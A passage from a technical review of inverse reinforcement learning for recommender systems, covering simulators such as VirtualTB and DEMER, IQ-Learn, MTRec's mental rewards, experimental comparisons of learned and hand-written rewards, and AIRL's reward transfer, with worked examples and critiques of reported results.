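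Adversarial training is better justified when the model has to produce whole visits. The GAN user model learns only from recorded histories, so its own clicks never affect what comes next during training. When it later serves as a simulator, its mistakes enter the history and can compound, as in behavioural cloning. A GAIL-style discriminator trains on the visits that the simulated user produces, so it can penalise visits that drift away from anything real users do.

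VirtualTB itself came from this approach. It was built using MAIL, which extends GAIL to imitate the shoppers and the platform at the same time. Each forms the other's environment, since the shopper responds to the platform's recommendation and that response becomes the platform's next input. InvRec's system-centred discriminator was therefore trained in a simulator built partly with another discriminator.

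*Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Shang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) extends MAIL for the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, which recommends programmes to drivers to help them complete more orders. Drivers also respond to things the data doesn't record, such as special events. The paper's method, DEMER, therefore has a platform policy, a driver policy and a hidden policy that represents these unrecorded influences. There is no data on the hidden policy, so DEMER trains it jointly with the driver policy. A single discriminator scores both the platform's recommendation in its context, with zeros in place of the driver's response, and the recommendation and response together. After training, DEMER keeps the simulated drivers but no longer uses the discriminator's reward.

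The table shows the correlation between the simulated and real trends in completed orders and driver income on later data (1 is perfect).

| Method | Orders | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning of drivers | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GAIL, imitating drivers only | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| MAIL, imitating drivers and platform | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DEMER, with the hidden policy | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating both sides. The hidden policy made little difference to these trends, although it improved the predictions of individual steps. Its only inputs are the driver's traits, the driver's last response and the recommended programme, so a concert that fills the streets can affect the policy only after drivers have responded.

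In a live test in three cities, drivers whose recommendations came from a policy trained in DEMER's simulator completed 11.7 percent more orders and earned 8.7 percent more than drivers under the existing policy. Shang and colleagues didn't run a live test of a policy trained with MAIL, so the gain can't be credited to the hidden policy.

### Rewards from a Q-function

The calculation is different for users who look ahead, but it doesn't require a discriminator either. Suppose a shopper who sees B clicks it 60 percent of the time. A click always leads to the accessory page, where the shopper clicks the accessory 75 percent of the time. Skipping ends the visit with a reward of zero, and γ is 0.9.

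A soft Q-function gives each action its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Click probabilities are a softmax of Q, and the value of a page is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. On the accessory page, clicking has a Q of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, so the page's value is log(3 + 1) = 1.39. On the first page, clicking B has a Q of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Turning the definition of Q around gives the reward:

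$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

The reward for B is 0.41 − 0.9 × 1.39 = −0.84. The shopper puts up with B to reach the accessory. The GAN user model can't represent this motive, so it would give B a reward of 0.41.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) builds an imitation method, inverse soft Q-learning, on this idea. Adversarial imitation searches for a reward and a policy at the same time. Since Q determines both, IQ-Learn replaces this adversarial search with a single maximisation over Q. On a simulated humanoid with one demonstration, it scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the demonstrator.

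When there are only records to learn from, and no environment to practise in, the method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]-\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'))^2\big]$$

over the recorded steps. The first term is the log probability of the recorded actions, so this is maximum likelihood again, as in Lemma 2. The second term penalises large rewards, which settles the level that the clicks leave open. It also distorts the fit. In the three-item example with α at 0.5, the rewards come out as 0.24, −0.41 and −0.83, and the model predicts shares of 54, 28 and 18 percent instead of 70, 20 and 10.

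Fixing the reward of skipping at zero avoids this distortion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that one can then recover the reward by training a classifier to estimate the action probabilities and using regression to estimate the future values that have to be subtracted. The calculation for B above did the same by hand. The recovered reward is only as accurate as the normalisation and the softmax assumption. Almost any behaviour fits a softmax model, so a good fit doesn't show that the recovered reward is the user's actual reward.

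### MTRec's mental rewards

*MTRec* applies inverse soft Q-learning to users of feeds and shops. The state is a user's history and the item on the screen, and the action is a positive or negative response, such as a click or a skip. The reward, which the paper calls a mental reward, represents the satisfaction the user feels afterwards.

The paper argues that this satisfaction is partly random. The same video may please someone on the train and annoy them at midnight, and a single average is the same for a video that always earns 0.5 as for one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. MTRec's network therefore outputs ten numbers for each action, intended as quantiles of Q, and uses their average as Q. Quantile methods normally penalise errors unevenly. To estimate a 90th percentile, for instance, they penalise guesses that are too low nine times as heavily as guesses that are too high,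 so the estimate settles where 90 percent of the observations lie below it.

But MTRec has no observed rewards to compare its guesses with. It applies the uneven penalty separately to the two terms of the objective above. The log probability is never positive and the squared reward is never negative, so the printed loss for quantile level τ reduces to

$$(1-\tau)\times(-\log\text{ probability of the action})+\tau\times(\text{penalty on the reward})$$

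At τ = 0.1 the fit to the clicks has nine times the weight of the penalty, and at τ = 0.9 it has one ninth of the penalty's weight. On a literal reading, the ten outputs differ in how strongly training shrinks the rewards, and their spread gives no information about good and bad days. The recommender then uses only a reward calculated from their average.

The mental reward doesn't rank items itself. It adds a term to the training of an existing recommender, which normally learns to predict clicks. Let F be the predicted probability of a click on an item that the user did click, and suppose the mental reward is −0.5 for clicking and 0.2 for skipping. The extra loss is

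$$-\big[-0.5F+0.2(1-F)\big]=0.7F-0.2$$

When a click seems to have been unsatisfying, this term lowers F, counteracting the usual loss, which raises F because the user clicked. A weight κ sets the balance between them. If the recommender already learns by reinforcement, MTRec adds κ times the mental reward to its existing reward. In VirtualTB, κ was 0.2, so most of the signal still came from clicks.

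Modelling the user as the agent assumes that users act to maximise their accumulated satisfaction and foresee where a click will lead, which is doubtful when a headline is misleading. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops part of this assumption by studying people who are still finding out what they like. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) objects that such rewards are only numbers and don't explain why a user acted.

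### Describing users instead of serving them

A user-centred model can also be used for research without a recommender. In *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025) studied 662 Reddit users and 5.9 million interactions to find out whether people who discuss the same topics also behave alike.

The researchers reduced each user's activity to 12 states, such as having just received a disagreeing reply, and 6 actions, such as starting a thread, replying in disagreement or waiting for an answer. A language model labelled the replies as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. The researchers then used maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network to infer a reward and a policy for each user. The policy is a table with one row per state and one column per action. To compare two users, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the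 users' policies in each state, giving more weight to the states that each user visited most.

Clustering the policies produced five groups. The largest, with 263 people, mostly commented directly on posts and only sometimes replied to other commenters. Another 124 were "Disagreers", who often answered disagreement with more disagreement and seldom waited for a reply. They were common in forums about news and politics, but only 5 of the 45 users from r/The_Donald were Disagreers. The researchers read a sample of comments from that forum and found plenty of abuse, but the users mostly agreed with one another about its targets. Users of the football and League of Legends forums behaved alike despite discussing very different things.

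These findings come from the policies, not directly from the inferred rewards. With almost 9,000 interactions per user on average, one could fill in much of a 72-cell table by counting how often each user took each action in each state. Yuan and colleagues don't compare the policies with such counts, so it is hard to say what IRL added. They also write that the Disagreers' purpose seems to be to disagree with others, but these users' behaviour alone can't establish what they want.

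## Have learned rewards beaten hand-written ones in experiments?

Learned rewards have beaten hand-written ones in only a few experiments, mostly in simulation. A clean experiment would train the same program once on each reward, then score both versions on something that neither reward contains. Two of the main studies of user behaviour come close. The GAN user model's learned reward produced a better recommender than a simple click reward when pages had three items, and an equally good one when they had five. *MTRec* improved several recommenders by adding a learned reward to their existing objectives. The other studies also changed the algorithm, the network or the data, so we can't credit their better scores to the reward.

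| Experiment | Demonstrator | Compared with | Did only the reward change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvRec and behaviour-tendency model, VirtualTB | A program trained in the simulator | Four other recommenders | No |
| Behaviour-tendency model, traffic | A program trained in the simulator | Four older learning algorithms | No |
| Behaviour-tendency model, gaze | People | Earlier IRL, cloning and object detection | No |
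| GAN user model, recommending | News readers | The same network with a click reward | Yes |
| MTRec, VirtualTB | Simulated shoppers | The same algorithms without the learned reward | Yes, but as an addition |
| MTRec, live test | Video viewers | The same model trained on clicks | Yes, but as an addition |
| GraphRAG-IRL | Film raters and video viewers | Logistic regression | No |

### A score made from the hand-written reward

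Xiaocong Chen and colleagues report that InvRec beat four other recommenders in VirtualTB, and they later reported the same for the behaviour-tendency model. Both papers measure success by a click-through rate (CTR), which they define as

$$\mathrm{CTR}=\frac{r_{\text{episode}}}{10\times N_{\text{step}}}$$

where r_episode is the total reward that the simulator pays during a visit and N_step is the number of pages. Each page shows ten items and pays up to 10 points. A visit of eight pages that earns 48 points therefore has a CTR of 0.6.

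CTR in VirtualTB is the simulator's hand-written reward, averaged over the visit and divided by ten. No recommender trained on a learned reward could score higher than one that maximised that average perfectly. A learned reward can still make training easier, for example by steering the policy towards good recommendations before it finds them by chance. But a high CTR in VirtualTB can't show that the learned reward captures what shoppers want any better than counting clicks does.

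The demonstrations added little information about shoppers either. They came from a program trained for 200,000 visits in the same simulator with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. InvRec then trained for another 100,000 visits, with a reward that still included the simulator's own. This stage used no recorded human actions, although the simulator had been built using real shoppers' records.

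Chen and colleagues also kept only the network structure of three of the four competitors (PGCR, KGRL and the GAN user model). This presumably removed the GAN user model's own learned reward. KGRL normally relies on a database of facts about the items, which VirtualTB doesn't have, and they acknowledge that this may explain its poor results. They didn't run the obvious experiment of training InvRec's own actor and critic on the simulator's reward alone. Their ablation study, which swaps out parts of the system, keeps the same reward and changes the algorithm that updates the policy.

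### How far to trust the simulator

In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built the original simulator from about 400 million records. They used a random policy to rank the goods for a share of Taobao's customers and recorded what those customers did. They then trained a generative adversarial network to produce shoppers with realistic traits and search requests. An ordinary network of this kind tended to produce only the most common kinds of shopper, so they added a term that rewards variety and another that keeps the mix of shoppers close to the real one. Finally, they used MAIL to train the simulated shoppers to buy, turn the page or leave much as the real ones had.

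They found that a powerful learning algorithm can overfit to the simulator, so that its policy does well with simulated shoppers and badly with real ones. The simulated shoppers are most reliable when the new policy resembles the one that produced the records, but a policy that stays close to the old one can't improve much. As a compromise, Shi and colleagues reduced the reward for unusual actions. An action in the simulator is a list of numbers that determines how the goods are ranked, and most of the recorded actions were short vectors. Their modified reward is

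$$r'=\frac{r}{1+\rho\,\max(\lVert a\rVert-\mu,\,0)}$$

With the settings used, ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the penalty halves the reward for an action of length 1.01. Policies trained with this penalty sold more in the real shop than policies trained without it. InvRec's reward has no such penalty, so some of its gains in VirtualTB may disappear with real customers.

*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists two further limits. The recommender outputs 27 numbers instead of choosing an actual item, and its output has no effect on what the shopper does in the next round. If the second point is right, the simulator barely tests long-term planning, which is the main reason to use reinforcement learning. Xiaocong Chen and colleagues, however, write that the shopper's interests change with the items recommended.

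### The same 36 results in three manuscripts

The InvRec paper and the 2021 paper report the same 36 click-through rates, the highest being 0.643 ± 0.061, so these figures can't show what the later model's changes added.

A later manuscript of the InvRec paper, from the repository of the University of Technology Sydney, contains the same 36 figures, but its main reward formula has changed from log D to the log ratio plus the user's feedback. Another passage still gives the old formula. Chen and colleagues write that this reward is for evaluating the learned policy and is quite different from one that reflects a user's preferences. In the first manuscript, they report that InvRec leads its competitors after 500 iterations of 100 visits each, and in the later one, after 5,500. Those 5,500 iterations would take 550,000 visits, but both manuscripts give the length of InvRec's training as 100,000.

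The later manuscript adds two more simulators, RecSim and RecoGym. InvRec did about as well as its competitors in both. Chen and colleagues suggest that these environments are too small for demonstrations to help much. RecoGym, for example, has only 100 users and 10 items. In 32 of the 36 settings, the RecoGym and VirtualTB results end in the same two digits, such as 0.0543 and 0.643. Separate measurements would almost never match this often, so there was probably a mistake in compiling the table.

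### Traffic lights and waiting times

The traffic test of the behaviour-tendency model is better than VirtualTB in one way, because its score differs from the hand-written reward. The program controls eight traffic lights in SUMO, a traffic simulator. At each step, the hand-written reward multiplies the average speed of the cars by the number that passed each light, and adds up the results. The score is the total time cars spend waiting.

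The hand-written reward can be higher even when cars wait longer in total. Suppose a light stays green for a main road for 1,000 seconds, and 400 cars pass at an average speed of 12 metres per second. The reward is 400 × 12 = 4,800, but five cars on a side street have waited the whole time, for a total of 5,000 seconds. If the light alternates instead, all 405 cars pass, the average speed falls to 10, and 100 of the cars wait 20 seconds each. The reward drops to 405 × 10 = 4,050, although the total waiting time is only 2,000 seconds. A program that maximises the hand-written reward would therefore keep the main road's light green.

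A learned reward could do better if the demonstrator took waiting times into account, as an experienced traffic officer would. Chen and colleagues had no such demonstrator for their road network, so they again trained a demonstrator with DDPG in the same simulator. The only training reward they describe for this environment is speed multiplied by the number of cars passed, which was also part of the behaviour-tendency model's reward. So neither the demonstrator nor the behaviour-tendency model provided information about waiting times.

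The behaviour-tendency model reportedly had the shortest waiting times in general, but the results appear only in a plot, without exact numbers. The baselines were Q-learning, deep Q-learning, SARSA and an advantage actor-critic. None of them used PPO, the newer algorithm used to train the behaviour-tendency model, and their descriptions mention no demonstrations. Either difference could explain the shorter waits. Training the behaviour-tendency model with PPO on the hand-written reward alone would have helped to separate these explanations.

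### The gaze test used real people

For the third test, Chen and colleagues used COCO-Search18, a public dataset of people's scanpaths (the sequences of points where their gaze rested) as they looked for a given object in a photograph. The demonstrations therefore came from the people whose behaviour the model was meant to predict.

The test has two main measures. Probability mismatch compares how quickly people and the model find the target. If 50 percent of people have found it after one eye movement and 80 percent after two, and the model's figures are 60 and 85 percent, the mismatch so far is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The scanpath ratio is the straight-line distance from the starting point to the target divided by the distance the gaze travels, so a gaze that goes directly to the target has a ratio of 1.

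| Method | Probability mismatch | Scanpath ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.862 |
| Behaviour-tendency model | 0.961 | 0.881 |
| Earlier IRL method | 0.987 | 0.862 |
| Object detector | 1.166 | 0.687 |
| Cloning, convolutional network | 1.328 | 0.706 |
| Fixation heuristic | 3.046 | 0.545 |
| Cloning, recurrent network | 3.497 | 0.406 |

The behaviour-tendency model has the lowest mismatch, but it beats the earlier IRL method by less than 3 percent, and the paper gives no margin of error.

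Chen and colleagues treat a higher scanpath ratio as better, which would make sense for a robot that has to find things quickly but makes less sense for a model of human behaviour. A program that always looked straight at the target would have a perfect ratio and would describe human search poorly. People have a ratio of 0.862, which corresponds to a path of 11.6 centimetres to a target 10 centimetres away. The behaviour-tendency model has a ratio of 0.881, or a path of 11.35 centimetres, so it searches slightly more directly than people do. The earlier IRL method has the same ratio as people to three decimal places, so it is the closer fit on this measure.

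None of the methods in the table learned from a hand-written reward, so the test can't show whether a learned one is better. It suggests that IRL can beat cloning on human data, but even that is uncertain. The gap between the two versions of cloning is far larger than the gap between the better version and IRL, and the methods didn't all use the same network.

The paper also offers three pictures as evidence that the learned reward is easy to interpret. The rewards are high around the targets, which are a pizza, a stop sign and a piano. This is sensible, but an object detector would highlight the same places, and three chosen examples are weak evidence about the rest of the dataset.

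### Predicting the next choice

A learned reward that describes users well should predict what they choose next. Xinshi Chen and colleagues tested the GAN user model's predictions on six datasets against those of recommenders that predict clicks directly. The table gives the percentage of pages on which the top-ranked item was the one the user chose. It includes only the better of the model's two versions and the best competitor for each dataset.

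| Dataset | GAN user model | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| Last.fm (songs) | 24.1 | 21.4 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| Taobao (purchases) | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| YooChoose (purchases) | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Ant Financial (news) | 42.1 | 41.9 |

The paper says that the GAN user model did significantly better than its competitors, but this is clear only on Last.fm. It did much worse on YooChoose, and the other four results are close. On Ant Financial, the only dataset with a log of what each user saw, the lead was 0.2 points. Its biggest lead, on Last.fm, depends partly on the researchers' guess about which other songs were available.

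The assumption about how users choose can matter more than the choice of method. On Yelp, assuming a decisive user instead of a softmax one raised the share of correct predictions from about 73 percent to 73.5, 78.8 and 76.1 percent in three random splits of the data.

Liang and colleagues ran a newer test of the same idea in April 2026 with GraphRAG-IRL. Their system has to find the film or video a person chose next in a list that also contains 99 random others. They measure success with NDCG@10, which is 1 if the system ranks the right item first, 0.5 if third, and 0 if below tenth.

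| Method | MovieLens | KuaiRand (short videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.223 | 0.301 |
| IRL, linear reward | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| IRL, neural network | 0.237 | 0.336 |
| IRL, neural network and graph features | 0.258 | 0.351 |

Logistic regression evaluates each item separately, while the IRL versions compare all 100 at once. This made no difference with a linear reward. The gains came only when Liang and colleagues replaced the linear formula with a neural network and added information from a graph of items, tags and similar users. They attribute the gains to the network in one place and to the joint comparison in another. Their ablation doesn't show which mattered more, because removing either one gives exactly the same score.

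They also didn't compare the learned reward with a hand-written one. Their system ranks better than a simple classifier, which is useful to a shop. But that isn't evidence for inferring rewards in particular, because in this one-step setting the "reward" is the same as a ranking score. Adding a stage in which a language model reorders the best 20 items raised the score by 16.8 percent on a larger MovieLens dataset with Claude Opus 4.6, but by only 1.4 percent with GPT-5.2.

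*MTRec* reports offline results for eight existing recommenders on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. The task is to predict whether a user will review a given item. Adding the learned mental reward to each recommender's training raised the area under the curve (AUC) in all 16 cases. AUC is the chance that a recommender scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The gains ran from 0.0003 to 0.0146, on scores of about 0.83 to 0.88, and the paper gives no margins of error.

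A second measure, normalised capped importance sampling (NCIS), rose much more, by 7 to 64 percent. The paper takes this as a sign that users would stay engaged for longer. NCIS multiplies the click probabilities that the recommender predicts along each recorded user's history. It then uses these products as weights in an average that is higher for recommenders likely to follow long histories.

Such a score can rise even when the recommendations don't improve. Suppose one user has a history of 2 items and another has 10. A recommender that predicts a click with probability 0.5 for every item gives their histories weights of 0.25 and 0.001, so the weighted average length is 2.03. If it predicts 0.9 for every item, the weights are 0.81 and 0.35, and the average rises to 4.41. Neither version ranks any item above another. The mental reward directly raises or lowers predicted click probabilities,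 so part of the large NCIS gain may come from higher predictions overall.

*MTRec* also compares its reward with one from ordinary inverse soft Q-learning, which doesn't model good and bad days. The *MTRec* reward had the higher AUC in 12 of the 16 cases and the higher NCIS in 15. Either reward produced most of the improvement over the original recommenders.

### Changing only the reward

Xinshi Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained two recommenders with the same cascade of Q-networks and the same simulated users. One received the learned reward, and the other received +1 for a click and −1 for no click. They also tested a simpler Q-network with the learned reward, and a greedy recommender that picks the items most likely to get a click now, without planning ahead.

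| Recommender | CTR, 3 items per page | CTR, 5 items per page |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade, learned reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Cascade, plus or minus one | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Simpler Q-network, learned reward | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Greedy, same user model | 0.67 | 0.71 |

CTR here is the number of clicks divided by the number of pages, and each figure has a margin of about ±0.03. With three items per page, the recommender trained on the learned reward had a CTR 6 points higher than the other, which is surprising because the other trained directly on clicks. With five items, the two were level. The researchers also measured the average learned reward per page, on which one would expect the recommender trained on that reward to score much higher. It scored 24.05 to the other's 22.17 with three items, but only 25.36 to 25.15 with five.

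They attribute the lead with three items to the learned reward's more detailed feedback. A plus-or-minus-one reward gives a barely interesting article and a favourite one the same score if the user clicks both. The learned reward scores them differently, so the recommender gets more information from each page. If so, the learned reward would help with training, as it may have in VirtualTB, but this wouldn't mean that clicks were the wrong goal. With five items, switching from the simpler Q-network to the cascade made a bigger difference than changing the reward.

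The test users were also models, because Xinshi Chen and colleagues couldn't experiment on Ant Financial's live service. They fitted a second user model to 1,000 readers and tested the recommenders on it. These readers were separate from the 2,500 whose data they used for training, which guards against memorising particular people but not against a mistake in the softmax theory. If real readers sometimes clicked on headlines they later regretted, the test model would also assign those clicks a high reward. The 50 repetitions behind each figure account for randomness in the users' clicks, but not for variation between training runs of a recommender.

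*MTRec* comes next closest to a controlled comparison. It trained two standard algorithms in VirtualTB, first on the simulator's reward alone and then with 0.2 times the mental reward added. It calculated CTR with the same formula as InvRec.

| Algorithm | Simulator's reward | With mental reward added |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.5435 | 0.678 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 0.7055 | 0.909 |

These are large gains, and the algorithm stayed the same within each row, but the second version also used more data. The mental reward was learned from 100,000 recorded visits, which the researchers had selected for an average CTR above 0.5. Those visits contain hints about which recommendations work, and the plain algorithms were not given them. Giving PPO the same visits in another way, for example by first training it to copy their recommendations, would show whether the reward itself caused the gains.

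*MTRec* interprets the gains as evidence that mental rewards carry more information about users' real preferences. But the score is the simulator's own reward, so the gains show only that the added reward helped the algorithms find more clicks. The plain algorithms had evidently not found the best policy for the reward they already had.

In the same table, SAC reached a CTR of 0.7055 with the hand-written reward alone, higher than InvRec's best of 0.643. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained for different lengths of time. Still, switching from PPO to SAC gained 16 points without any learned reward, so InvRec's lead over a handful of older or incomplete recommenders is weak evidence for learned rewards.

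### What happened with real users

The live test of *MTRec* is the best evidence that a learned reward can be useful in practice. *MTRec* added its learned "mental reward" to the training of an existing click-prediction model on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. The two versions ran side by side for seven days, and average viewing time was about 7 percent higher with the added reward. The reward was the main difference between the versions, so its effect is much easier to isolate than in most simulator experiments.

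Viewing time is itself a proxy. A longer visit may mean that people enjoyed the videos or that the platform got better at keeping them from leaving, and nobody asked the viewers which it was. The existing model was also easy to beat on this measure because it had trained only on clicks, and a video with a misleading title can get a click without holding anyone's attention. A designer could write a reward for viewing time directly, but the test didn't include one, so we don't know whether the mental reward would have beaten it.

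The researchers looked for signs that the mental reward measures satisfaction. In the Amazon books data, the average reward fell over the first ten steps of a user's history, which they attribute to people getting tired. Some actions that users took also had a low estimated reward. The researchers count these as cases where behaviour and preference disagree, but the estimates could equally be wrong. They call a direct check almost impossible because nobody has recorded the true mental rewards. Amazon reviews come with star ratings, though, which would have allowed a rough check. The researchers list the lack of a thorough evaluation as a limitation and plan large studies with people.

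Earlier live tests used adversarial learning to simulate users, and trained policies on hand-written rewards. Shi and colleagues trained a search policy in the simulator Virtual Taobao, then tested it on real customers against two policies that had learned directly from past purchases. Customers bought something on 10.1 percent of the pages ranked by the new policy, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 percent for the other two, and revenue rose by more than 2 percent. The new policy's hand-written reward was 1 for a purchase and 0 for anything else. The discriminator's reward was used only to make the simulated shoppers realistic. Didi Chuxing took the same approach in a successful test with drivers.

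Both companies therefore gained from learning how people respond, without learning a reward for the final policy. Shi and colleagues also tested whether the adversarial method helped by building a second simulator with behavioural cloning. Policies from both simulators lost some of their advantage on later data, but the one from the cloned simulator lost it faster and did worse than random choice after a month. These tests used simulators that MAIL had built from the later data, which may have favoured the policy trained with MAIL. The live test didn't include a policy trained with cloned shoppers, so the 2 percent gain in revenue doesn't show how much the adversarial method contributed.

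## Does a learned reward survive a change in the environment?

A learned reward can survive some changes in the environment, but a GAIL-style discriminator alone is not enough to learn such a reward. If a shop redesigns its pages so that the same click leads somewhere new, shoppers' preferences stay the same, and a reward that captured them would still be correct. If the shop gains new customers, the old reward is correct only as far as their tastes resemble those of the customers in its records. If an existing customer's preferences change, the correct reward changes too, so any fixed reward goes out of date.

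Most of the experiments concern the equivalent of a redesign. They use simulated robots and mazes, and change what actions lead to.

### How a reward gets tied to one page layout

Reward shaping adds a term to the reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. To construct it, choose any number Φ for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward r with

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

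where s' is the next state. With γ = 1, a visitor gains a page's potential on arriving and loses it again on leaving, so the extra terms cancel over the visit.

Suppose a start page has two buttons. Button a opens page X, which is worth 0 to the shopper, and button b opens page Y, which is worth 1. Let Φ(Y) be 3 and every other potential 0.

| | Click a | Click b | On X | On Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
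| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

Under the shaped reward, clicking b still brings more than clicking a, since b totals 3 − 2 = 1 and a totals 0. Now the shop swaps the buttons, so that a opens Y and b opens X. If the reward for each button stays as it was, clicking b brings 3 + 0 = 3 and clicking a brings 0 − 2 = −2. A policy trained on this reward clicks b and ends up on the worthless page. With a reward that depends only on the page, clicking a brings 1 and clicking b brings 0.

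Shaping does no harm if the program recalculates it from the page that opens. Clicking *a* would then earn 3 − 2 = 1 again. Shaping causes problems when the learned reward attaches the 3 points to the button, which can easily happen if the discriminator takes only a state and an action.

The clicks can't reveal the mistake because they don't fully determine the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that connects IRL with economics, explains this by counting unknowns. For 10 pages with 3 actions each, a reward for every page and action has 30 unknown values, but the click probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, because they add up to one on each page. This leaves one free number per page, and Kang shows that these free numbers correspond exactly to the choice of Φ.

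### How AIRL separates the reward from the layout

AIRL's state-only version is designed to remove this ambiguity. Fu and colleagues keep AIRL's discriminator, which contains the policy's own probabilities, but split its learned function f in two:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s)$$

The function g is the reward to keep. The function h learns the shaping and can be thrown away after training.

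The derivation takes three steps:

1. As in the simpler version, f ends up equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, which for a maximum-entropy demonstrator is the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).
2. If each action has one certain result and the true reward depends only on the state, then Q(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s').
3. Therefore f = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). This has the same form as the definition of f, with r in place of g and V in place of h.

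In the two-button example, with γ = 1 and pages X and Y worth 0 and 1, a maximum-entropy shopper clicks b on 73.1 percent of visits. The values of f for the two clicks are the logarithms of their probabilities, −1.313 for a and −0.313 for b. Both values contain the same g and h for the start page, so their difference of 1 must equal h(Y) − h(X). On X and Y, the shopper can only leave, so leaving has probability 1 and f is 0. This gives g(X) = h(X) − h(exit) and g(Y) = h(Y) − h(exit). So g(Y) is 1 higher than g(X), which is the true difference, and g doesn't depend on which button the shopper clicked.

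Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward, whatever the actions lead to. They give two theorems for cases where the true reward depends only on the state:

- Suppose IRL finds a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour in one environment, and that this environment meets a condition called decomposability. Then the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant, and is disentangled.
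- Conversely, a reward that is disentangled for all possible environments must be state-only.

Decomposability requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A site where lists lead only to products, and products only back to lists, does not meet this condition. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, adding 1.8 points to every list page and subtracting 2 from every product page would not change the best policy, because the gain on a list page is cancelled by the discounted loss on the next product page (0.9 × 2 = 1.8). If a redesign then let lists lead to other lists, a policy trained on the altered reward might never leave them. The original site would meet the condition if shoppers could also stay on a page for a step, since a list page could then lead to both itself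 and a product.

### A moved wall and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward. After they replaced the transition probabilities, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal, while one trained on AIRL's state-action reward did only slightly better than random.

Next, they trained an agent to reach a goal in a maze by going left round a wall, then moved the wall so that the agent had to go right. New policies consistently reached the goal only when trained on the reward from the state-only version of AIRL. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked. Transferring GAIL's policy directly also failed, with a score of −29.9.

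The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, then trained a new policy using the reward learned before the change.

| What they transferred | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from the earlier whole-sequence method | −43.4 |
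| GAIL's policy | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn round to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that nobody had demonstrated. GAIL's policy, which had run almost perfectly on four legs, didn't move forward.

This is good evidence that a suitable learned reward can transfer better than a copied policy, but not that learned rewards transfer better than hand-written ones. The "true reward" in these benchmarks is itself hand-written, and training on it scored more than twice as much as training on AIRL's learned reward. The comparison was bound to favour the hand-written reward, because the same reward was used to calculate the score. Whether a learned reward would do better on an independent measure remains open.

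The state-only restriction also lowered AIRL's scores when the environment stayed the same. The score fell from 1,839.8 to 891.9 on half-cheetah, a running robot, and from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3 on the undamaged ant. A state-only reward can't directly penalise an action for being tiring or expensive, so it suits tasks where that matters less well. A shop that expects no redesign would have little reason to use the restriction.

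### Uncertain results and the choice of algorithm

The theory is weaker when actions have uncertain results, as when B leads to an accessory page only 80 percent of the time. AIRL's f is then a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also give an example that satisfies decomposability but in which the shaping can still vary between states. One of its three states leads to all three with equal probability, and each of the other two leads only to itself. All three are linked, but the random transition fixes only the average shaping of the states it leads to.

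Zhang and colleagues propose a replacement condition. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the best policy, and I the identity matrix. The rank of P − I (its number of independent rows) should be one less than the number of states. Their argument for this condition has a gap. They average the equations over the policy's actions, and for any γ below 1 the averaged equations have a solution whatever error the learned reward contains. They then solve the equations with the error set to zero, which assumes the result they need.

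Their experiments have a more practical lesson, which is that the best algorithm for imitation can be the wrong one for transfer. On four simulated robots, AIRL imitated the demonstrator faster and better when soft actor-critic (SAC) trained the policy than when PPO did. But SAC adds a bonus for randomness, weighted by α. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator maximised the plain reward, a reward learned with SAC contains the extra term

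$$\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

The extra term depends on how predictable the demonstrator's next action is, and therefore on the old environment. It would cancel if the demonstrator's behaviour included the same bonus, as AIRL's derivation assumes.

They compared the algorithms in five transfers, three between mazes and two from the ordinary ant to an altered one, in one case with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Learning the reward with PPO and then using SAC to train a policy in the new environment worked best, and came close to training on the true reward. This also worked with rewards saved at several randomly chosen points late in training, so the result didn't depend on exactly when training stopped.

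### Discriminators that forget bad behaviour

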